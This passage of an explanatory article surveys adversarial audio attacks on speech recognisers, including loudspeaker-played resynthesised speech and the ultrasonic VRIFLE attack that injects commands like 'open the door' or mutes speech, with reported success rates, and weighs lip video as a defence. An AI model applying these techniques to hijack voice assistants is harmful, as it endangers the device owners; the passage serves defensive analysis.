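After playback, the model's output was also less certain. Perplexity, which is 1 when a model assigns full probability to every fragment, averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the perturbation. A system that uses uncertainty to measure reliability might detect this and give the lip video more weight.

But an attack played in a room doesn't have to be loud. Liao and colleagues played their resynthesised speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played the same way. They used 100 utterances from three people in an indoor setting, so other rooms might give different results.

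This attack replaces the whole voice, so it suits a soundtrack better than a live conversation, where the speaker's real voice would also reach the microphone. Similarly, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, consider quiet perturbations for online videos with automatic subtitles, but for live conferences they consider music optimised to survive playback. An attacker who edits a video file can also see the lips and optimise against them, so lip reading is a more promising defence in the live case.

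### An attack that people in the room can't hear

VRIFLE, an attack by Li, Zeng and colleagues, avoids the trade-off between loudness and secrecy by transmitting the perturbation as ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Imperfections in the microphone convert it to audible frequencies in the recording, so the recogniser can receive very loud interference while people nearby hear only the user.

VRIFLE uses one perturbation to make the recogniser output a chosen command instead of what the user says, and another to mute any speech that follows. The researchers optimised both against DeepSpeech2, an older audio-only recogniser, using 896 spoken commands with random timing, loudness and room echo. They then simulated the ultrasonic transmission and tested the perturbations on 29,150 new commands. The first perturbation changed 18,946 of them (65%) to "open the door", and the second silenced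 27,531 (94%).

In physical tests, the first perturbation succeeded every time at distances up to 9 metres and 89% of the time at 10 metres. It worked in just over 55% of attempts when it was as loud as the user's voice, and in 95.5% when it was 5 dB louder. At 10 dB louder, it overrode every command.

These levels correspond to SNRs of 0, −5 and −10 dB, where lip video prevents many errors in ordinary noise. If lip video gave a 5 dB benefit here, as it does in babble, a perturbation 5 dB louder than the voice would act like one of equal loudness, and its success rate would fall from 95.5% to about 55%. The attacker could restore the original rate by making the perturbation another 5 dB louder, and people would still hear nothing. The benefit could be closer to the 18 dB measured with one competing speaker if the model processed the perturbation as another person's voice, but nobody has tested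 this.

In a live conversation, the attacker also can't fit the perturbation to the lip movements in advance, because VRIFLE has to work whatever the user says. An attacker who knew about the camera could optimise the perturbation over many videos of people talking, as Li, Zeng and colleagues did over many spoken commands. But that one perturbation would have to overcome many different lip movements, which is probably harder than overcoming a single known video.

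Lip video may help most against muting. A system could notice that something is wrong just by detecting that the user's mouth is moving while the transcript stays empty, which is much easier than reading the words. It could then ask the user to repeat the command, even if its lip reading were too poor to recover the words.
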